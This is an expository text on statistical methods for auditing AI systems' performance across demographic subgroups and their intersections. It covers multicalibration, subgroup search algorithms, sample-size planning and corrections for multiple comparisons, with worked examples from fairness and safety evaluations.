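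Even a clear interaction doesn't explain why a group fares badly. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and found that researchers overwhelmingly reduced intersectionality to fairness measures for demographic subgroups. It calls for researchers to also examine the social conditions and decisions behind unequal results. Reporting a group's results can show where to investigate, but finding the cause may require talking to the people affected.

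### An order for choosing combinations

An evaluator should start by reporting results for each trait on the shortlist separately. These results draw on the most cases, and they show the effect of each trait, which is needed to predict results for combinations.

The next pairs to report are those the evaluator has a specific reason to check, chosen before looking at the results. The reason might be a likely cause of poor results, a legal requirement or an earlier finding. A test of self-harm advice could include teenagers who write in a dialect, because a model that handles the dialect poorly may also miss the slang teenagers use to describe distress. A face-recognition test should include darker-skinned women, because *Gender Shades* found that commercial gender classifiers had their highest error rates on this group.

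Extra test cases for these pairs are worth creating. In a chatbot test, the evaluator can write each request in four versions: with neither trait, only one, only the other, and both. The evaluator can then calculate the interaction directly from the four failure rates, and keeping the rest of the request the same rules out many other explanations for the differences between them. The evaluator should publish the combined rate even if there is no interaction, because readers can't assume that the effects of the two traits add together. They usually didn't in Khorramrouz and Levy's tests of hateful requests about combined groups.

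The evaluator needs only to screen the remaining pairs, and should look both for high failure rates and for rates far from their additive predictions. Screening only for interactions would miss the older dialect writers whose separate risks add up to 9%, and screening only for high rates would not indicate the cause. The evaluator should correct for the number of pairs tested in both screens.

The evaluator should treat the screen's results as suspicions and test them on new cases before reporting a problem. When Rahul and colleagues repeated part of their audit with 5,000 new descriptions, only about half of the flagged pairs were significant again. Combinations of three or more traits are rarely worth screening this way, so the evaluator should add them only for a specific reason or leave them to an algorithm designed to search larger sets of groups.

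The report should also list the pairs that had too few cases to test. Rahul and colleagues left out 47 combinations of caste and class for this reason. A reader who saw only the flagged pairs could easily have concluded that caste and class did not interact.

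## Searching for groups nobody named in advance

Screening pairs of traits can miss a group that three or four traits define together, and it can't find a group whose trait nobody put on the list. An algorithm can search thousands or millions of possible groups for those that a system serves unusually badly. Much of the research on such searches began with a problem that Kearns and colleagues named fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing voting districts to favour one party.

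### Fairness gerrymandering

In their example, a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A system accepts all the Black men and white women, and rejects everyone else. The table gives the acceptance rates.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system can accept Black and white people at equal rates, and men and women at equal rates, while rejecting every Black woman and every white man. Failure rates can likewise be equal across race and across gender but differ between combinations of the two.

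A developer can produce this pattern unintentionally. Adjusting a system until its results match for each race and each sex does not limit how much they differ between combinations of race and sex. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data.

Reporting the four combinations would expose the problem here, but it can reappear in larger combinations. Suppose each of three unrelated traits occurs in half the population, and a system fails everyone who has an odd number of them. The failure rate is then 50% in every group defined by one or two of the traits, and only groups defined by all three reveal the pattern. With ten yes/no traits, an evaluator would have to check 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups to rule out every such pattern, because a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each trait.

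### What multicalibration requires

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a stricter standard than ordinary calibration for systems that output probabilities. When a multicalibrated system predicts a 30% chance of an event, the event happens about 30% of the time within every group in a large family of groups, which may overlap.

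Formally, someone chooses a family of groups *C* and a tolerance α. For every group *S* in *C* and every predicted probability *v*, the system must satisfy:

|(share of positive outcomes among members of *S* who receive *v*) − *v*| ≤ α

With α = 0.05, a 30% prediction must come true for between 25% and 35% of the women who receive it, and the same applies to the over-60s and every other group in the family. The definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group from this requirement, because some predictions go to too few members to check.

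A weaker standard compares only the averages for each group:

|(average prediction in *S*) − (share of positive outcomes in *S*)| ≤ α

Researchers now call this multiaccuracy, and Kim, Ghorbani and Zou used it as the standard for the automated auditor they tried on the *Gender Shades* portraits. A system can meet this standard and still make serious errors. Suppose half of a group's members will repay a loan and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the rest. A system that predicts a 100% chance of repayment for a random half of the group and 0% for the rest has the right average, but half of its predictions are wrong.

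Neither standard can cover every possible group, because in hindsight one can always find some people who did better than the system predicted. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask whether the algorithm missed a pattern it could have found or these people were simply lucky. They judge the system only on groups that a rule of limited complexity could have picked out beforehand, which they call computationally identifiable. The permitted rules might be all combinations of up to four traits, or all small decision trees, which sort people through a short series of yes/no questions.

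Multicalibration requires predictions to be accurate within each group, but it allows results to differ between groups. Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and a company that predicts genetic risk should say so. Its predictions must still be accurate both for Ashkenazi customers and for everyone else, so it can't give all Ashkenazi customers the same high number if its data show differences in risk among them.

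### Correcting one group at a time

The usual algorithm alternates between searching for a badly predicted group and correcting the predictions for it. Suppose a chatbot comes with a second program that estimates the probability that each answer is wrong. The program's estimate is 30% for every answer, and 30% of the answers are wrong. The chatbot has four user groups of equal size. An auditor, an algorithm that looks for groups with inaccurate estimates, can use age, dialect and combinations of the two.

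| Users | Answers that are wrong | Initial estimate | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, standard English | 22% | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| Adults, dialect | 26% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Teenagers, standard English | 26% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Teenagers, dialect | 46% | 30% | 46% | 46% |

The auditor finds the largest gap among teenagers who write in a dialect, who get wrong answers 16 percentage points more often than the program estimated. The algorithm raises the estimate for this group to 46%. The largest remaining gap is for adults who write in standard English, so the algorithm lowers the estimate for them from 30% to 22%. Every group's estimate is now within 4 points of its actual error rate, so an algorithm with a tolerance of 5 points stops.

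Overlapping groups make this harder, because a correction for all teenagers also changes the estimates for some dialect writers, and may make those worse. The algorithm therefore checks every group again after each correction. It can't go on forever, because every correction reduces the average squared error of the estimates by a known amount:

reduction = share of cases corrected × gap²

In the example, the first correction reduces the average squared error by 0.25 × 0.16² = 0.0064. If the algorithm corrects only sets that contain at least a tenth of the cases and have a gap of at least 5 points, each correction reduces the error by at least 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025. The error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 4,000 corrections.

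This calculation also shows that each correction makes the predictions more accurate, provided there are enough data to measure the gaps. That addresses a common worry about fairness methods, that helping some groups makes a system less accurate overall.

### Why the search is a learning problem

With only two traits, an auditor can check every group. With 18 yes/no traits there are about 387 million groups (3¹⁸), and rules that add up weighted traits can define infinitely many. Kearns and colleagues showed that the auditor can train a model instead of checking a list.

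If a group has an unusual outcome rate, an auditor can use membership in it to predict outcomes. In the gerrymandering example, a rule based only on race or only on sex predicts who gets accepted no better than a coin toss. A rule that predicts acceptance for Black men and rejection for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Conversely, if any permitted rule predicts the system's decisions clearly better than guessing, it identifies a group that the system treats differently. Any algorithm that is good at learning such rules is therefore good at auditing.

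Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast algorithm can always find a good rule when one exists, even if the rules can only combine yes/no traits. No fast auditor can guarantee finding every badly served group either.

Ordinary learning methods often work well in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search a dataset on communities and crime for groups defined by weighted sums of 18 protected attributes. But a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a group, because an evaluator can test that group but can't tell whether a search missed one.

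### The choices that remain

An evaluator who searches for groups is still choosing them, because the search can use only the features in the data. If nobody recorded dialect, the evaluator can find dialect writers only through a recorded trait that correlates with it. The search also depends on the recorded outcomes. If the judges of a chatbot's answers overlook insults written in a dialect, the evaluator will find no problem with those answers.

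The rules an auditor may use to define groups matter just as much. In the gerrymandering example, an auditor limited to single traits would find nothing and stop, while one that could combine two traits would find the problem on its first search. Richer rules let an auditor find more groups, but those groups take more data to check and are harder to explain.

Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, propose finding groups by clustering the population instead of defining them by combinations of traits. They treat the population as a mixture of clusters, so a person's most likely group depends on who else is in the data. Their method can count each error against the person's most likely cluster or divide it among clusters according to the person's probability of belonging to each. Someone still has to choose the features, the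 number of clusters and the type of distribution each cluster can have.

### How much data multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how many labelled cases an algorithm needs to learn a multicalibrated predictor. If the family of groups grows as the required error ε shrinks, the algorithm needs about 1/ε³ cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. Plain calibration needs about 1/ε². For an error of 0.05, these formulas give 8,000 cases for multicalibration and 400 for plain calibration. Halving the error requires eight times as many cases for multicalibration and four times as many for plain calibration.

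Plain calibration needs few cases because a system can achieve it by predicting the population average for everyone, and estimating one average to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases. The hardest families of groups require about 1/ε separate estimates like this. At an error of 0.05, that means 20 estimates with 400 cases each, or 8,000 cases in total.

With a fixed number of groups, the number of cases multicalibration needs also grows only as 1/ε², but it can still be large. Five overlapping groups can divide people into 2⁵ = 32 sets, and estimating an average for each at an error of 0.05 would take 32 × 400 = 12,800 cases. All these figures describe the worst case, and they are useful mainly for showing how quickly the number of cases needed rises with precision. They also show how much the algorithms have improved, since in the same terms the original 2017 algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷ cases,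 or 1.28 billion at the same error.

### Checking someone else's predictor

A regulator or customer usually has to check a predictor that another organisation trained. Okoroafor (2026) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that this check can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated predictor from scratch.

To measure a predictor's multicalibration error, the auditor adds up a group's gaps across all the predicted values, then looks for the group with the largest total. A group's predictions may be too high at some values and too low at others, and the auditor doesn't know the pattern in advance. A predictor that uses 20 different values has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns, and each needs its own search. Okoroafor proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that for some families of groups each search is fast but no fast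 algorithm can closely approximate the largest total.

The swap error is easier to compute and lets the auditor choose a different group for each predicted value. For 20 values, it takes only 40 searches, with one at each value for predictions that are too high and one for predictions that are too low. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a regulator can safely pass a predictor whose swap error is low. If the swap error is high, the ordinary error may still be low.

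The swap error is the easier measure, but it needs more data than the ordinary error. The amount needed for either depends on how flexible the rules are, which computer scientists measure by the largest number of cases that the rules can split in every possible way. If that number is 10, the predictor uses 20 values and the target precision is 0.05, the ordinary error needs about (10 + 20) / 0.05² = 12,000 cases and the swap error about (10 × 20) / 0.05² = 80,000, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

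### Multicalibration at Meta

In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the largest use of multicalibration so far. Meta runs their program, MCGrad, on hundreds of models that together make more than a million predictions a second. An engineer lists the features to protect, such as age and country, but doesn't have to define groups such as adults in the United States.

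MCGrad trains a series of decision trees to correct a model's predictions, using the protected features and the model's current prediction as inputs. Including the prediction lets the trees find errors that affect, say, older users only when the model gives them a high probability. The program then feeds the corrected predictions into another round. It stops when another round would not improve predictions on cases it has set aside.

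Meta compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts all of a model's predictions along a single curve. In live tests on 27 models, MCGrad did significantly better on 24, and Meta adopted it for those. The tests show that MCGrad can run at a very large scale and improve a product. They are weaker evidence that it helps badly served groups, because Meta judged each test by the performance measure chosen for that model, not by errors within groups.

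Tax and colleagues measured errors within groups on 11 public datasets. Across a large set of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56% and beat every other method on 10 of the datasets. On short lists of groups that earlier researchers had drawn up, it came first on only five datasets. Two of the competing methods took those lists as input, so telling an algorithm which groups matter may still be worthwhile.

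The researchers also report that many of Meta's engineers struggled to define relevant groups and lacked guidance on how to do it. They conclude that companies will adopt a method only if it removes this burden. That is reasonable, but MCGrad corrects predictions without showing who had been getting bad ones. With its default settings, each round can add as many as 94 trees, and one dataset needed 35 rounds, so reading the groups off the trees would be impractical.

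### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

Medical researchers have searched for groups that weren't defined in advance. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the test images into 15 groups, based on the model's predictions and on numerical descriptions of the images from a general-purpose vision-language model.

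The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 clusters, and from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded information such as sex, age, race and the direction of the X-ray. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the clusters expose larger gaps than a traditional analysis does.

This comparison makes the clusters look better than they are. The algorithm used the model's predictions to form them, and the three clusters with the lowest accuracy all contained unusually many images that the model had classified as positive. In the least accurate cluster, the model correctly classified 98% of the images with an enlarged heart but only 2% of those without one. Any group assembled from a model's positive predictions will show this pattern. Across the other 12 clusters, accuracy ranged from 83% to 92%, a narrower range than for the recorded groups.

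The model detected between 10% and 50% of enlarged hearts in those 12 clusters, compared with 39% to 60% in the recorded groups. Forming clusters from predictions could explain some of this spread too. But the rate differed by 24 percentage points between two clusters of patients with support devices, such as tubes, and nothing in the records explained why.

The clusters were related much more strongly to how the X-ray was taken, and to devices visible in it, than to sex or ethnicity. A hospital could act on a finding about the direction of an X-ray, even though no law or questionnaire would list X-ray direction as a group. However, Bissoto and colleagues described seven of the 15 clusters as wholly or partly "unknown", even though they had more than 80 kinds of recorded information.

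### Confidence scores for language models

A chatbot's records may contain almost no information about its users, so researchers have had to build groups from the conversations. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, wanted to estimate accurately the probability that a language model's answer was correct. They were concerned that these scores could be too high for answers about academic citations and too low for answers about US state capitals. They grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and by a language model's answers to yes/no questions about each prompt, then corrected the scores for each group in turn.

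Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found that grouping answers by topic can hide large errors in confidence scores. They added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or checked a step. Among computer-security answers with confidence scores of 70% to 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the scores looked accurate. But when the model had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though the two sets had almost the same average score.

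On four question-answering benchmarks, adding the reasoning groups reduced the squared error of the scores by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topics alone. The error also fell when Fedorova and colleagues applied the method to predicting unsafe responses, a task closer to a safety evaluation. The main experiments used only one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B.

These groups contain answers, not people. Like face recognition results broken down by hairstyle, they help an engineer find the cause of a failure but don't show which people it affects.

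### Searching for high failure rates

Most safety evaluations produce a list of safe and unsafe responses, with no predicted probabilities to calibrate. An evaluator can still use the search by recording each failure as 1 and each safe response as 0, then predicting the overall failure rate for every case. If that prediction is wrong for a group, the group has an unusual failure rate. Multiaccuracy is enough for this purpose because the initial prediction is the same for every case.

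Suppose the overall failure rate is 6%. Each failure then counts as 1 − 0.06 = +0.94, and each safe response as −0.06. The auditor looks for the rule whose members have the highest total score. A group with 500 cases and 70 failures scores:

70 × 0.94 − 430 × 0.06 = 40

This is the group's size multiplied by its gap. Its failure rate is 14%, so 500 × (0.14 − 0.06) = 40. Standard learning algorithms can search for such a rule if they accept a weight for each case. The million patterns in Okoroafor's example require only two searches here, one for groups with too many failures and one for groups with too few. Each search can still be hard if there are many possible rules.

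After the algorithm finds a group, it should correct the prediction for that group's members before searching again. Otherwise, it may report the same failure several times, such as first for teenagers who write in a dialect, then for girls who do, then for 15-year-olds who do.

Harmful compliance and wrongful refusal need separate searches, one on hostile prompts and the other on harmless ones. Kearns and colleagues similarly use only the cases in which the correct answer is no when they look for unequal rates of false alarms. Within each search, the evaluator can also use the failure rate for each type of prompt as the baseline, instead of the overall rate. The search then finds groups that have more failures than their mix of prompts would predict, and is less likely to pick out people who merely ask harder questions.

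The final corrected predictions describe how the system's risk varies among its users, but correcting them does not change the system. If the chatbot fails teenagers 14% of the time, a prediction of 14% for teenagers satisfies multiaccuracy, but the chatbot is still unsafe for them.

### Groups too small for the search

The score favours large groups because it multiplies the gap by the group's size. A group of 5,000 cases with a gap of 1 percentage point scores 50, while the group of 500 with a gap of 8 points scores 40. Kearns and colleagues' proposed fairness standard uses the same weighting, and Himmelreich and colleagues object that it holds small groups to a lower standard. If one group is a tenth the size of another, its gap can be ten times as large before it exceeds the limit.

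*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* also weights each group's error by the group's size. The 8,000 cases for an error of 0.05 therefore guarantee nothing for a group that makes up less than 5% of the population.

Himmelreich and colleagues add that the weighting can discourage an evaluator from collecting more data. In their example, a group with a gap of 70 points stays within the limit of 0.01 when it makes up 1% of the data. If the evaluator collects more cases until the group makes up 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014). The system would then fail, even though its treatment of the group hasn't changed.

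An evaluator can remove this incentive by using each group's share of the population instead of its share of the test set, though that wouldn't help a group that really is small. Kearns and colleagues have a good reason for the weighting, since a sample can't give a reliable estimate for a tiny group. But an unreliable estimate is a reason to call the group's result uncertain rather than to treat the system as fair to that group.

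Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead set a minimum group size and apply the same tolerance to every group above it. A minimum size is better for reporting because the evaluator can state it and readers can see which groups the search left out. An evaluator who suspects that a system fails a small group should name that group in advance and collect enough cases to test it separately.

### Naming a group and acting on it

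A search may find a group that nobody can describe. An engineer can still look at examples from an unnamed cluster and collect more data like them. Bissoto and colleagues also showed that training with the cluster labels could reduce some of the gaps. But patients can't find out whether they belong to an unnamed cluster, and a regulator can't easily require a company to protect one.

Restricting the search to combinations of two or three recorded traits ensures that every result has a plain description, but it misses groups that only a more complex rule could identify. This restriction is usually the right choice for a published safety report. A developer looking for faults can also search with more complex rules and treat unnamed clusters as leads. Even a clearly described group may have no obvious meaning. If a chatbot fails left-handed users in one city, the evaluator should suspect chance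 or a problem with the data before looking for discrimination.

### Confirming a group on new cases

A search selects the groups with the highest measured failure rates, so those rates are usually too high. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time for every group, and an evaluator checks 1,000 groups with 100 test cases each. About two of those groups will have a measured failure rate of 20% or more by chance. If the evaluator tests them again on new cases, their rates should fall to about 10%.

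The simplest safeguard is to set aside some of the test cases before the search begins. The evaluator writes down the exact rule that defines each group the search finds, then measures that group's failure rate on the cases set aside. All the cases from one person, or from variations of one prompt, should stay together, since otherwise the same chance pattern can appear in both sets. The usual correction for running many tests then has to cover only the few groups the evaluator tests on the cases set aside, not the thousands searched.

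The evaluator can't keep adjusting the search and checking it against the same cases, because the adjustments gradually fit the search to those cases. The correction algorithm has the same problem, since each correction depends on earlier ones based on the same data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues considered drawing a new sample for every correction, but this would take too many cases. They instead used techniques from differential privacy, which add random noise so that no single case has much influence on the result. MCGrad uses its set-aside cases to determine when to stop, not to confirm that any particular group had a problem.

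For a chatbot, the evaluator can often write new prompts for the suspected group, which is better than relying on leftover cases. The evaluator can write matched versions of each prompt, with and without the group's traits, to test whether the gap is real and whether those traits cause it. If the gap disappears, the evaluator should publish that too, because anyone else who searches the original data will probably find the same group.

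## How many test cases each group needs

The number of new cases an evaluator needs to confirm a suspected failure depends mainly on how large a gap the evaluator wants to detect and how many groups the test compares.

### The standard error of a failure rate

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that results from chance. For a failure rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases:

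standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured failure rate. If a chatbot fails in 10 of 100 conversations, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 3 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 4% to 16%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many cases.

The example audit in the Rules of the City of New York includes a group of 17 Native American women. The tool selected seven of them (41.2%), compared with 52.2% of white men, the most selected group. The impact ratio is 0.789, just below four-fifths. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90.

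The standard error for the 17 Native American women is 12 percentage points. The simple interval is unreliable for such small groups, so Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use the Wilson interval in *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing groups in medical imaging. With seven of the 17 women selected, the Wilson interval runs from 22% to 64%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.23. Even if the tool's true selection rate were the same for Native American women and white men, a group of 17 would have a ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time.

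Under the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a low ratio may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculates that, without such a check, the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and wrongly flags a substantial share of fair procedures.

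The number of useful cases can be much smaller than the total number of test cases. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) tested a content moderation system on 790 items. The system wrongly blocked safe items 8 percentage points more often when their language was unidentifiable than when it was English. But only 12 safe items had no identifiable language, and the system blocked two of them. If it had blocked only one, the rate would have been slightly lower than for English. The test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size, so the paper reports the result as inconclusive.

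### Planning a test

The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power. Evaluators usually aim for 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. To tell failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, each group then needs about this many cases:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. For failure rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 cases per group. An evaluator with 6,000 test conversations can cover about 13 groups. The table shows how quickly the number of groups falls as the gap between failure rates gets smaller.

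| Failure rates to tell apart | Cases per group | Groups from 6,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 197 | 30 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 13 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,468 | 4 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 | 2 |

Real audits often have far fewer test cases than they need. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict clinical risks, estimates that detecting a 5-percentage-point gap in the share of true cases a model finds takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. The number is high partly because only patients who turn out to have the condition count towards that share. None of the audit's 78 groups was large enough. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

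### When a group has no failures

If the system never fails in a group's *n* test cases, the upper 95% bound on its true failure rate for that group is about 3 ÷ *n*. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. A higher rate would make no failures even less likely. The standard error formula is misleading here because it gives zero, as if the true rate were certainly zero.

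*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. If the prompts were divided equally among 13 groups, each group would have 40, and the upper bound for each would be about 7%. A model could therefore refuse every prompt and still have a serious problem in any one group.

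Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 test cases with no failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. A budget of 6,000 conversations is therefore enough to test 20 groups for the 1% rate or two groups for the 0.1% rate. Kaur concludes that public test suites, taken whole, are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The shortage is worse for individual groups, since each has only a fraction of a suite's cases.

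### Why interactions need more cases

The gap between two groups compares two halves of the data, but an interaction compares four quarters. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman works out what this costs. With *N* cases in total and a standard deviation of σ for individual results, the two standard errors are:

- Main effect (the average gap between two halves): 2σ ÷ √*N*
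- Interaction (the difference between two such gaps): 4σ ÷ √*N*

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. Because halving a standard error takes four times the data, an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the sample, and an interaction half that size needs 16 times the sample. Detecting a gap between 5% and 10% takes about 860 cases in total, so an interaction of 5 points would take roughly 3,500 and one of 2.5 points nearly 14,000. A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern, with the required sample rising from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624 as the interaction halves each time.

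Some interactions are easier to find. In the earlier example, a chatbot fails 9% of older dialect writers and 2% of everyone else. The interaction is 7 points, twice the average effect of dialect (3.5 points), so detecting either one takes the same sample size.

Gelman also warns about significant results from tests that are too small. A test with 80% power for a main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half its size. When the interaction is significant in such a test, its estimate is on average more than three times too large. An evaluator who publishes only significant interactions will tend to exaggerate them.

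### Why repeated answers are not independent cases

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators often collect several. Suppose an evaluator collects 20 answers to each of 50 prompts, and the chatbot always fails on five prompts and never on the rest. The failure rate is 10%, but a different set of 50 prompts could easily have included two or eight that the chatbot fails. The standard error should therefore be based on 50 cases, which makes it 4.2 points. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would understate it as 0.9 points.

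Usually the answers to a prompt are similar but not identical. Statisticians estimate how much information they add with the design effect, where *m* is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. With 10 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 526 independent cases. In the example with 50 prompts, the correlation is 1 and the design effect is 20, which gives 50 cases.

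The same problem arises with questions that share a source. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. On MGSM, which translates the same maths questions into several languages, accounting for the translations nearly doubled it.

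Repeating prompts still helps a little because it removes some of the randomness in each answer. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, a second answer to each question reduces the variance (the squared standard error) by a third, and four answers reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. NIST describes a model that separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. Evaluators can use it to decide whether to add new prompts or collect more answers to the ones they have.

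Reports should also make clear what they count. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, which reported a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, but the card didn't give the total number of harmful ones. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful.

When the cases come from real people, the number of people matters most. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) estimates that a typical comparison needs about 35 speakers per group. Recording each speaker for longer makes that speaker's error rate more precise, but doesn't show how much speakers differ. Standard corrections for repeated measurements also need many independent units, such as people or prompts, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values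 in language models, cites a minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 units, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time.

Evaluators can use fewer cases by giving every group a version of the same prompts, because differences in difficulty between prompts then largely cancel out. Miller recommends this paired comparison for two models, and the same mathematics works for two groups. If the results for matched versions have a correlation of 0.5, distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 230 prompts per group instead of 430. This works only when the evaluator writes the prompts, because real users' conversations don't come in matched versions.

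### How chance creates gaps between groups

Suppose a system fails 10% of the time for each of 20 groups, and an evaluator tests 50 cases per group. Each group's measured failure rate then has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 20 such estimates are on average 3.7 standard errors apart, or about 16 points. If the evaluator had divided the same 1,000 cases evenly among five groups, the average gap would have been about 5 points.

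Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common measures of the differences between groups, including the best-to-worst gap, the best-to-worst ratio and the variance. All six exaggerated the true differences. The error tends to be worse for traits with many small groups, so an evaluator could conclude that a system varies more by language than by age only because there are more languages than age groups.

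New York's impact ratio has the same weakness because it divides every group's rate by the highest group's rate. In the city's second example, the highest rate is 75%, shared by the 16 Hispanic men and the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. If the fourth man in the smaller group had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and White men's impact ratio would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.35 with no change in their own results.

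Lum and colleagues recommend using the variance because its error is easy to correct:

true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

In the example with 20 groups, chance alone produces a variance of about 18 (4.2²). If the typical observed spread were 6 points, the observed variance would be 36. The corrected variance would then be 36 − 18 = 18, and the true spread would be about 4 points.

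A confidence interval for this figure needs a second correction. Evaluators often use the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test cases and recalculates the figure for each, and each redraw adds more random variation. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance, so the true variance was zero. The 95% intervals never included zero with only the first correction, but included it 99.7% of the time with both.

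In another test, on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and by age in the share of high earners the model identified. With the correction, both intervals included zero. Some differences may still exist, but there was too little data to establish them.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

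A family-wise correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. The simplest version, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as Xiang and colleagues did. Holm's version, which Sutariya and Petersen use, is slightly less strict. It ranks the p-values (the probabilities of seeing a difference at least as large by chance) from lowest to highest. With 20 tests, it compares the lowest with 5% ÷ 20, the next with 5% ÷ 19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

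A false-discovery correction limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% limit, the Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the lowest p-value with 1/20 of 5%, the second lowest with 2/20 of 5%, and so on. It finds the highest p-value that is below its own threshold, then flags that group and every group with a lower p-value. The table shows the five lowest p-values from an invented test of 20 groups. The other 15 are all above 0.05.

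| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Holm's method flags one group and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that the choice of method should depend on what the auditor is claiming. An auditor who certifies that a system works adequately for a list of groups needs family-wise protection, because a false assurance can leave people exposed to harm. A false-discovery correction is enough for flagging groups to investigate, where some false alarms are acceptable.

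For certification, Cherian and Candès calculate bounds that hold for every group at once. They redraw the test cases many times and, in each redraw, record the largest error in any group, after adjusting for group size. A high percentile of these errors gives the margin for the bounds. The method can cover thousands of overlapping groups, but its guarantee holds only for large samples. In simulations with 100 cases, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held only about 82% to 84%.

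Researchers tested a method for flagging groups on COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Using records of 6,781 people, they looked for combinations of race, sex and age in which COMPAS wrongly labelled people high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. They allowed an expected 10% of flags to be false. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, a pattern that an analysis by race alone would miss.

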